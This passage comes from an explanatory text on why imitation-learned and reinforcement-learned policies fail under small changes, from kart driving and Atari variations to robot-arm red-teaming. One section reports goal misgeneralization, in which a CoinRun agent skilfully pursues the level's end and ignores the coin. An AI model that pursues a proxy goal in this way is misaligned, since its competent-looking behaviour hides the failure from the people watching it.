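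The method is a lot of work for the expert, who has to supply an action at every step in situations that the policy's driving produced. The computer records these corrections but does not carry them out, so the expert's joystick movements don't steer the kart. In the simplest version, 20 rounds on Star Track require 19 laps of corrections, about 1,000 per lap. The developer also has to run policies that still drive badly, which is harmless in a game but could wreck a real car.

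Researchers have nevertheless used it on real machines. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees nearly as well as the pilot did. Many of its remaining failures occurred because its policy had no memory. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Corrections couldn't fix this, because they can't teach a policy to react to something absent from its input.

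### When longer tasks need not be harder

The T² bound suggests that plain copying is hopeless for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic in some settings. They analysed behaviour cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's recorded action. Developers train language models in the same way. For a deterministic expert, the policy's shortfall in expected reward is at most

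8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of possible total reward, |Π| the number of policies the developer is choosing among, n the number of demonstrations and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails.

The length of the task, T, does not appear in the bound. If the reward is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, R is 1, and a task ten times as long needs no more demonstrations for the same guarantee. If the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T, much more slowly than T².

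Foster and colleagues improve on step 2 of the proof above, which added up the chances of a disagreement over all T steps. If disagreements are concentrated in a few rollouts, that sum counts the same bad rollout many times. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a rollout. With the log loss, this chance falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the demonstrations.

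They experimented with two tasks of varying length, which were controlling a simulated walking robot and playing the Atari game BeamRider. After adjusting for the scale of the rewards, they found that the copied policy's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the task grew longer.

The theorem holds only if the developer's policy class contains the expert's exact policy and that class's complexity doesn't grow with the length of the task. Bagnell had called the first condition generally far too strict. A weighted sum of a few hundred pixels almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so the theorem doesn't contradict what happened on Star Track. Using one network for every step usually satisfies the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with T² if the expert acts partly at random and every step carries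 a reward. Foster and colleagues themselves think that DAgger's practical benefits are probably real and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A policy that chooses between buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. Its chance of disagreeing with the expert is therefore close to 1 at every step, which makes the bounds above useless. The policy's performance then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

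Let x be a vehicle's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose that it halves at each step if the policy does nothing about it:

next x = 0.5x + a,

where a is the policy's correction. If all the demonstrations stay exactly on the path, x is always 0 and the data contain no information about how to respond to any other value. Suppose the trained network happens to output a = 0.7x. The distance now grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and a deviation of one millimetre becomes about nine metres after 50 steps. On the demonstrations, this policy's error is zero.

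In this example a policy could avoid the problem by doing nothing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that some systems have no such remedy. In these systems the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even so, the copied policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

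The result assumes that the learner has only the expert's recordings and does not know how the system responds to actions. It also assumes that the copied policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and that any randomness in its actions does not depend on the state. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's responses would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce what the expert did in the demonstrations. Whatever the learner chooses, deviations grow in at least one of the two systems.

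When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type, the learned policies did better at first than random actions or no action at all, but worse later on. Their result is stronger for systems that are unstable when left alone. For some of these, no method that learns only from the expert's runs can prevent error from growing exponentially.

These are worst cases built for the proof. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, but its policy got no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. This fits Star Track, where the demonstrated laps were nearly identical and adding more of them did not help.

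A developer can create this spread deliberately. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carried them out, but recorded the actions the expert had intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small pushes. They mixed these runs with undisturbed ones and proved that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to T, if the system and the policies are smooth enough. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger, without asking the expert to correct the learned policy. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones made the learned policy fail badly. The experts in these tests were trained policies, and Zhang and colleagues warn that random pushes may be undesirable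 in highly dexterous work.

### Why predicting several actions at once helps

Most current robot policies that learn from demonstrations predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using a new observation. Researchers call this action chunking. It helps, which is surprising because engineers normally want a machine to react to what it sees as quickly as possible. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to compound its errors.

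Zhang and colleagues give a different reason, based on stability. In the example above, the policy responded wrongly to a shrinking deviation at every step and made it grow. Suppose the policy instead plans four corrections from one observation and expects the deviation to halve each time. The corrections are then 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875 times the original deviation. The real deviation rises to 1.2 times its original size, then falls to 0.95, 0.65 and 0.41. If the policy had made a new observation at every step, the deviation would have about doubled over the same four steps.

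To test this, they trained policies on a simulated task of hanging up a tool and varied how many predicted actions the robot carried out before predicting again. Carrying out slightly longer sequences, or chunks, raised the success rate drastically, while predicting longer sequences without carrying out more of each one made much less difference. The policies received the full state of the simulation, so missing information can't explain the gain. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without constant correction. Many robot arms avoid this problem because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to the commanded position.

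Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding error but dispute that it does so by reducing the number of decisions. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones. The table gives their success rates on Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks, and on the tool-hanging task from the Robomimic benchmark.

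| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from a delayed observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, with a random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

An older observation can help because errors had less time to accumulate before it was recorded, so it is closer to the training data. It also helps with pauses. People who demonstrated opening a drawer paused briefly at the handle, and a policy that receives only the current image can't tell how long it has waited. Pauses can't fully explain the benefit, though, because Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much such behaviour the demonstrations contained and how much chunking helped.

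Delay alone did not match chunking on the tool-hanging task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to "implicit ensembling". A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many delays, and using all the predictions in turn works like combining several models. Choosing the delay at random recovered most of the gain. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 rollouts per policy and task, random delays matched or beat chunking, while a fixed delay generally fell short.

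The two accounts are partly compatible. Zhang and colleagues studied trained experts and policies that received the full state, and they say that other effects probably contribute. Lazzati and colleagues mostly used camera images and human demonstrations, with 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, so Lazzati and colleagues' explanation does not fully apply to faster control. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test of Zhang and colleagues' assumption for a given task. The test disturbs one action by about the size of the policy's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and tracks how the initial error spreads.

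### From a small outside change to a large failure

The kart fell off the track even though the track had not changed. A change in conditions can start the same drift sooner or more often.

A small change in conditions may raise the error rate at each step. Suppose that different lighting lowers a policy's agreement with the expert from 99.9% of steps to 99%. A test on single images would show a drop of only 0.9 percentage points, but the share of 100-step rollouts without any mistake falls from 90% to 37%. If the policy can't recover from a mistake, most rollouts now fail.

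A change in conditions can also cause the first deviation. A bump pushes the kart sideways, or a robot arm trained by behaviour cloning reaches for an object that is a few centimetres from its usual place. The policy then starts in a situation for which it has little training data, and each error can take it further from the demonstrations. If nothing brings it back, a small change can lead to a much larger failure.

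DAgger and added noise make a policy more likely to recover, but only from the kinds of deviation that occurred during data collection. A policy that has learned to steer back from the edge of Star Track relies on how that edge looks. On a track with different colours, the same weighted sum of pixels could give a different steering angle, and the kart might not turn back.

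## Game-playing agents when one element of the game is changed

The kart policy had copied a person who hardly ever drove near the edge of the track. Reinforcement learning avoids that gap in the training data because the policy practises in the situations its own mistakes produce, but only within the game it trains on. Video games are convenient for testing how much of the skill carries over when a game changes, since a researcher can change one element and leave the rest alone. Most of the experiments use games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers in this field call a game-playing policy an agent.

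### Breakout with a raised paddle

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the standard game with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, then tested it with the paddle raised by a few pixels. The agent averaged 0.60 points per game. Their own model, trained on a smaller version of Breakout, averaged 41.42.

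Their model receives a list of objects instead of an image. It learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle, and works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Raising the paddle doesn't change these rules, so the model can use them to make a new plan. A3C instead learns to map images directly to actions, and every image in its training had the paddle at the same height.

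Kansky and colleagues did not report the agent's score on the unchanged game, so it is unknown how far its score fell. The agent had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies often use, so it may never have played well. It also had to identify the objects for itself. When object information was added to its input, its average score rose to 11.10, though scores varied widely both with and without that information.

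In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2019), an A3C agent scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout. Gamrian and Goldberg then added one of four things to the picture: a brick-sized rectangle, a square that moved from time to time, green lines, or diagonal lines. The ball and paddle behaved as before, but the agent never scored more than 3 points on the altered versions.

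Gamrian and Goldberg also traced the failure to how the agent processed the altered images. They trained a second network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game, and passed the redrawn frames to an agent that scored 302 on ordinary Breakout. Without further training, the agent scored between 300 and 362 on the four altered versions. It could still decide where to move the paddle once the picture looked familiar. They chose among redrawing networks by the agent's score in the altered game, so the result depends on some access to the new conditions. Continuing to train the old agent on an altered game was no faster than training a new one from scratch.

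### One filled line in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed something that matters in the game, unlike a stray rectangle in the background. They used Amidar, in which the player runs along a grid of line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and avoids five enemies. They built an editable copy of the game and trained an agent on it with a refined form of DQN, a method that estimates the future reward from each possible action.

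They then filled in one segment before play began, which brought the board slightly closer to completion, but the agent collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. In other tests they filled one to four segments or started the player somewhere else. The agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had covered a single segment. An agent trained from the beginning on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, so the altered game was not much harder to learn.

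The agent's predictions of future reward did not reveal its failures. In ordinary play they were slightly too high or slightly too low, but in the altered games they were always too high.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, recall that they came to look for brittleness while trying to build software that could explain the agent's moves. An explanation might be that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. The software's explanations never made sense. After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the software and tested it on altered boards. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a scene the script doesn't cover.

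### Changing a game through its memory

HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), made the same kind of test possible on dozens of games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing a zero into each turns every car black. Other changes require working out which cell to alter. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the program overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.

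The collection grew from 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variations of over 33 games a year later. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games' logic from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

Most of the variations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) make a game easier. If an agent's score falls after such a change, extra difficulty can't be the reason. A lower score in a harder game would reveal little about what the agent had learned, because a competent player would score less too. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people do at least as well after it as before.

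To check that, they recruited people online and kept data from 128 of them, each of whom played one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played one variation for another 15. The agents came from six reinforcement-learning methods, had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and could not learn during the test.

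Blüml and colleagues measured each player's change as

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the score in the original game, M′ the score in the variation, and R and R′ the scores from pressing buttons at random in each. In Pong, for example, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. An agent that falls from 18 to −15 goes from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a change of −85%.

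People improved greatly on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on two more. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and noticeably worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the six methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 games, and the other methods lost more. The table gives average scores before and after the change for people, IMPALA and PPO, another widely used method. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

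| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong, opponent still after its return | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
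| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

When the shields in Space Invaders were moved three pixels to the right, the DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475, while people's scores rose slightly.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The paper's title overstates what these scores show. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three quarters but was still about seven times the human score. Across all 32 variations of 17 games, its typical score stayed above that of professional game testers. The experiment compares how much each player's score changed rather than who plays better.

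The conditions also favoured people. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played it. The averages are rough because only eight or nine people played each game. In the altered Frostbite, the 95% interval for people runs from 1,369 to 15,306. None of this can explain why the agents' scores fell so sharply, but it may have enlarged people's gains.

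A more serious difficulty is that a game can be easy for a person and hard for reinforcement learning. In Kangaroo, the player climbs to a stranded joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. When one variation made the climb safe by removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts, people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431, and PPO's fell from 13,525 to zero. This drop is not clear evidence of brittleness, because PPO also scored zero when Delfosse and colleagues trained it for 10 million frames on a version of Kangaroo without these dangers. Without monkeys to punch, the agent has to climb a long way before it receives any reward, and random exploration may never get it there. The original agent had probably learned to earn its points from the monkeys and had little reason to climb. That is a real gap in its skill, but removing the dangers did not make the game easy for PPO to learn.

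Some simplifications did help agents. In Star Gunner, three of the six methods, including IMPALA, more than tripled their scores when the flying enemies stayed still. The human study did not include that variation.

### The shortcut in Pong

Pong doesn't have this problem, and it shows most clearly what an agent had learned instead of the game. The opponent follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. An agent can return the ball by watching the ball or by matching the height of the opponent's paddle.

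The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task depends on. Agents that rely on the paddle and agents that don't earn about the same reward in ordinary Pong, so the score doesn't distinguish them. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem, called underspecification, in image classifiers.

HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variation of Pong distinguishes agents that track the ball from agents that rely on the opponent's position. At each step while the ball is moving towards the agent, the software writes the opponent's old height back into memory, so the opponent stands still. The ball moves as before, so the change doesn't hurt a player who watches it.

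Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the altered version, on a scale from −21 to 21. PPO agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1 on it. The same method could therefore learn the altered game fully, and the first agents failed because of what they had learned to rely on. Blüml and colleagues later found similar drops for five of the six methods they tested. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, which suggests that its agents depended much less on the opponent. The paper's claim that agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm is therefore too strong for this game.

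Researchers already had importance maps, which shade the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but these did not reveal the shortcut. For the Pong agents, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope to see in an agent that plays properly. They show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's decision, but not how. The shading would look much the same whether the agent used the paddle to aim its shot past the opponent or to work out where the ball is.

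Changing the game answers that question directly because it breaks the link between the two cues. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both approaches. It tracks which objects Atari agents attend to during training, and at regular points it also tests Breakout agents with recoloured bricks.

### Skill that serves the wrong goal

The agents in altered Pong and Amidar stopped playing competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a different failure in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

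Delfosse and colleagues describe such agents as having learned a sub-goal, reaching the end, instead of the true objective. The cause resembles the one in Pong, in that two cues always coincided in training. The consequences can be worse than when an agent stands still, as in Amidar. That failure is obvious, and a robot that froze in the same way would probably do limited damage. But an agent that keeps its skill can go a long way towards the wrong place, and someone watching it clear every obstacle might not notice a problem until the end.

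A tester scoring rollouts in the altered CoinRun should use a measure tied to the coin, because measures such as distance covered or obstacles cleared would show no loss in performance.

### Training on many variations

Even crude variation in training helped an agent play altered versions of Amidar. Witty and colleagues had the agent make 50 random moves at the start of every training game, so it began playing from different positions on the board. Its reward in the altered games was almost twice the standard agent's. Longer training without this variety slightly reduced performance in those games.

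CoinRun allows much more variety because a program generates its levels, so an agent can train on thousands and face new ones in the test. Druce and colleagues compared two methods, PPO and DQN, as the number of training variants grew. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO could handle 90% of new ones and DQN 80%. This confirmed an earlier finding by CoinRun's designers that methods like PPO, which adjust the policy directly, need less variety than methods like DQN.

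In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested how well such training generalizes. They varied the physical settings that determine how each system moves in six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a one-legged robot hop. Agents trained on settings drawn from a moderate range coped fairly well with new settings from the same range, but had more difficulty with settings outside it.

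Packer and colleagues also tried two methods designed to help agents handle changed settings. One trains only on the settings where the agent currently does worst. The other gives the network a memory so that the agent can infer the current settings as it plays. Plain reinforcement learning on varied settings generally did better than either, although the first method helped PPO on some tasks.

Roboticists use the same idea, under the name of domain randomization, to prepare a policy in simulation for a real machine. A simulator never matches reality exactly. The developer therefore draws new settings ξ for each simulated attempt, such as the friction of a surface or the mass of an object, from a chosen distribution p. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

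the average of J(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p,

where J(π, ξ) is the expected reward under those settings. If p is wide enough, the real world may be just one more variation to the policy.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy entirely in randomized simulations to turn a block in a robot hand to one requested orientation after another. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without randomization.

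### What variation leaves out

Domain randomization has the same limit as importance weighting. If p gives no weight to a setting, the average above contains no information about it. Widening the range of friction adds no information about the colour of the floor, and a developer can only randomize what someone has thought of. To catch the failure at Ultra Robotics' customer site, the engineers would have had to vary the age of shipping labels.

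CoinRun's training levels varied widely in layout and appearance, but the coin was always at the end of the level. If the coin is worth one point and lies elsewhere in a share r of the training levels, a policy that always runs to the end loses, on average, at most r points per level compared with one that seeks the coin. When r is zero, the two policies earn the same however many levels there are, so adding levels helps only if some of them place the coin away from the end.

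Another approach is to leave irrelevant details out of the agent's input, so that it doesn't have to learn to ignore them. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image hardly react to changes of colour. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, the performance of one such agent, which chooses actions with decision trees, fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. It still fell a lot on others, mainly where the change affected gameplay.

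Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, identify one reason. Most of these agents receive each object's position on the screen, so a cauldron five pixels to the player's right is a new input at every place it can occur. They replaced these positions with positions relative to the player. If the whole scene moves by an amount b, then

(p + b) − (p_player + b) = p − p_player,

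and the agent's input stays exactly the same.

Shifting the picture in this way reduced the performance of an agent that worked from pixels by 88%. An agent that received screen positions lost 50%, and the same agent with relative positions lost about 1%. On a set of HackAtari variations, switching from screen positions to relative positions cut the loss from 30% to 4%. The pixel agent lost only 7% there, so relative positions protected little better than plain images against those changes. These percentages are not comparable with those in the 2025 study, because the selection of games and the length of training differed.

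The method needs software that finds every object correctly and a person to choose which object to measure from. In Tag, a simple chasing game that Derstroff and colleagues built, the agent made 22.4 catches per game when they measured from the player and 0.7 when they measured from an irrelevant moving object. The guarantee holds only when everything on the screen moves together. Raising only the paddle in Breakout would change its distance from the bricks and the walls, so the agent's input would change and the guarantee would not apply.

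## A robot arm and a table raised by a few centimetres

In Breakout, Kansky and colleagues' A3C agent scored almost nothing after they raised its paddle by a few pixels. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *Predictive Red Teaming*, with a robot arm at Google DeepMind. They used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a policy to grasp objects on a table. The policy succeeded in about 65% of rollouts in nominal conditions, but in about 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres. Its success rate hardly changed when a person stood closer to the table than anyone had during training.

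The figures are rough because they come from 30 rollouts in nominal conditions and a little over 20 in each changed condition, but a drop from 65% to 10% is too large to be due to chance.

### Why an engineer would expect the opposite

An engineer could reasonably have worried about a person near the table and ignored a change in the table's height. The demonstrations showed many objects in many places on the table, so a different height looks like one more change of position. A person changes the image much more, and policies that work from images often fail after irrelevant visual changes. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent, for example, failed when a stray rectangle appeared on the screen.

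However, the objects' positions in training varied only across the surface of the table. Suppose the overhead camera hangs at a height H above the table, and an object lies at a distance x from the point directly below the camera. Its distance from the centre of the image is proportional to x/H. If the table rises by h, this becomes x/(H − h). A policy that still assumes the old height will reach for

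x′ = xH / (H − h).

If the camera is one metre above the table and the object is 40 cm to the side of the camera, raising the table by 5 cm makes the policy reach 42.1 cm to the side. It therefore aims about 2 cm too far out and 5 cm too low.

I made up these numbers. Majumdar and colleagues did not establish why the policy failed, but their set-up fits this explanation. A motion-planning program produced the demonstrations from a 3D scan of the scene, which gave it each object's height. The policy had only colour images and the positions of the arm's joints. As long as the table's height never changed, the policy could learn to grasp without estimating height. A second camera on the wrist could have revealed the error as the arm approached, but little in the demonstrations would have taught the policy to correct it.

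In Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, the new table height counts as a behavioural change and the person as a purely visual one. The policy also received a small patch of the overhead image around the object it had to grasp, which may have helped it ignore the person.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions in which a system fails. This is slow on a real robot, and building a simulator realistic enough for a policy that works from camera images can take months. Majumdar and colleagues developed RoboART ("robotics automated red teaming"), which predicts a policy's success rate in a new condition without running the robot there. It needs the policy, its success rate in nominal conditions, and photographs from the start of nominal rollouts.

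The tester first chooses the factors to examine, such as the colour of the light or the presence of a person. For each factor, the image generator Imagen 3 edits the nominal photographs following a written instruction, such as to add a person behind the table. It edits the overhead and wrist images separately. For table height, the researchers had it recolour the mat on the table and then enlarged the part of the image containing the table. The prediction for height therefore reflects a change in colour as well as size.

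Image generators make mistakes, so RoboART produces four versions of each edit. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, compares them with the original and picks the best. If none matches the instruction, RoboART discards the photograph.

The next step is to measure how unfamiliar each edited photograph is to the policy. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses an action. RoboART compares embeddings instead of pixels because a policy may ignore a change that is obvious to a person. The distance between two embeddings u and v is

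d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The anomaly score of a photograph is its average distance from the k most similar nominal photographs.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an edited photograph has the embedding (3, 4), and three nominal photographs have (4, 3), (0, 5) and (5, 0). Their cosine distances from the edited photograph are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40. With k = 2, the anomaly score is the average of the two smallest distances, which is 0.12.

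RoboART then needs a threshold above which a photograph counts as an anomaly. It takes n nominal photographs that were not used in training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold τ to the score in position

⌈(n + 1) × R⌉,

where R is the nominal success rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If n is 19 and R is 0.65, this is the 13th score. A new nominal photograph then has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, which matches the policy's 35% failure rate. This technique is called conformal prediction, and the guarantee holds only if the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the 19.

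If the 13th score is 0.10, the edited photograph with a score of 0.12 is an anomaly. RoboART repeats this for every edited photograph and predicts

success rate ≈ 1 − share of edited photographs that are anomalies.

If 88 of 100 photographs edited to show a different table height are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 12%. The choice of threshold makes the formula roughly correct in nominal conditions, but whether it also works in other conditions has to be tested.

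### Five hundred rollouts to check the predictions

Majumdar and colleagues tested two diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of movements. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in nominal conditions. One was a hybrid that chose a single target position while the arm was far from the object, and a motion planner moved the arm there. The other predicted detailed movements throughout.

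The twelve altered conditions were red, green and blue lighting, red, green and blue table surfaces, four distracting objects (two rubbish bins, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a different table height. For each condition, RoboART made its prediction from 100 edited photographs. The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times in the real condition, for more than 500 rollouts in total.

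The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the plain diffusion policy. RoboART also ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For the hybrid policy, it correctly predicted that distracting objects and the person would do little harm, coloured lights and surfaces would do more harm, and changing the table height would do a lot of harm. It also correctly predicted that the plain policy would cope worse than the hybrid with blue light and a different table height.

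Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of 20 rollouts, which is fair for the hybrid policy but generous for the plain one. With 20 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, chance moves the measured rate by about 9 points on average, and by less if the true rate is closer to 0 or 100%. Using only 100 edited photographs raises the expected error to about 10 points. The hybrid policy's error is about as small as this test could show, while the plain policy's is nearly twice as large.

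The results also depend on the settings. When the researchers varied k and the number of nominal photographs used for comparison, the average error ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for the hybrid policy and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the plain one. The main results use settings at the low-error end of both ranges. A developer who had not yet run the robot in the altered conditions would not know which settings were best.

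To test the anomaly detector separately from the image editing, the researchers ran it on real photographs from the altered conditions. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, but these estimates are noisier because there were only about 20 photographs per condition. For the plain policy, the usual threshold marked most of the photographs as anomalies, so the researchers loosened it by calculating it for a nominal success rate of 80% instead of 65%. Here too, without results from the robot, it would be hard to know that the threshold needed loosening.

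Some conditions are especially difficult for RoboART. Edits that change the lighting leave the shadows unchanged. An added object can differ in shape or position between the overhead and wrist images, because the generator edits them separately. RoboART also can't detect a change that doesn't show in the images. For example, if Murugan and colleagues' heavier block had the same size and colour as the original, RoboART would predict no drop in success.

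Majumdar and colleagues did not test how well experienced engineers could predict the same twelve results, so the evidence that people misjudge these conditions is mainly the contrast between the table and the person.

### Collecting data where the policy is likely to fail

A developer can use such predictions to decide which demonstrations to collect next. RoboART predicted that the hybrid policy would do worst under blue light, on a blue surface and at the different table height. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took about an hour each. They then trained the policy further on a mix of 80% old and 20% new data.

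The policy's success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in the three conditions. It also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other coloured lights and on the other coloured surfaces, which the new data did not cover. Performance in nominal conditions improved too. A sevenfold improvement is possible only if the original success rate was at most about 14%, so the gains would sound smaller in percentage points. Still, three hours of data collection made a big difference to a policy that already had more than 3,000 demonstrations.

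The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to RoboART. To find out, the researchers would have needed to train another policy on 300 new demonstrations collected in conditions chosen at random or by an engineer.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) is a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for finding conditions in which a robot policy fails. It learns from a limited set of successful and failed rollouts under different conditions, such as changes in lighting, table colour or the object to grasp. An embedding places conditions with similar outcomes close together, so RoboMD can also estimate the risk of failure in untested conditions.

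In a simulated lifting task, further training on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised a policy's score from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all the known failures used about seven times as much data but raised the score to only 85.5%. This is evidence that choosing the right failures matters, but it comes from one simulated task.

Given one successful and one failed rollout, RoboMD ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average across three simulated tasks. The best general-purpose vision-language model in the comparison was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On 21 conditions that RoboMD had not seen, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%, depending on the task.

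*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) also addresses which data to collect. For each factor, it estimates a separate curve relating performance to the amount of data. In some of its simulated tasks, one factor is table height, which varies by up to 2.5 cm in either direction.

### Searching for a shape that makes a policy fail

RoboART tests conditions that someone has listed. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead searches automatically through changes to one condition, the object's shape. The method starts with a computer model of the object, made of small triangles. It moves some points on the surface, called handles, and keeps others fixed. A solver then bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.

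If M is the original shape, θ the movements of the handles and J the policy's success rate in simulation, the search looks for

θ* = the plausible θ that minimises J(π, D_θ(M)),

where D_θ(M) is the deformed shape. The search runs as follows.

1. Choose the handles and the fixed points. A person can do this, or a vision-language model can suggest handles that would produce realistic shapes and are likely to cause failure.
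2. Generate a set of random deformations.
3. In each deformation, move a random selection of the handles by a further random amount.
4. Run the policy on every deformed object in simulation, from many starting positions.
5. Keep the deformations with the lowest success rates and copy them to replace the others.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the worst shape found, which Goel and colleagues call a CrashShape.

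They tried this on policies for grasping household objects, opening drawers and inserting a USB plug. The worst shapes reduced the success rate by between 62% and 99% of its original value, depending on the task and who chose the handles.

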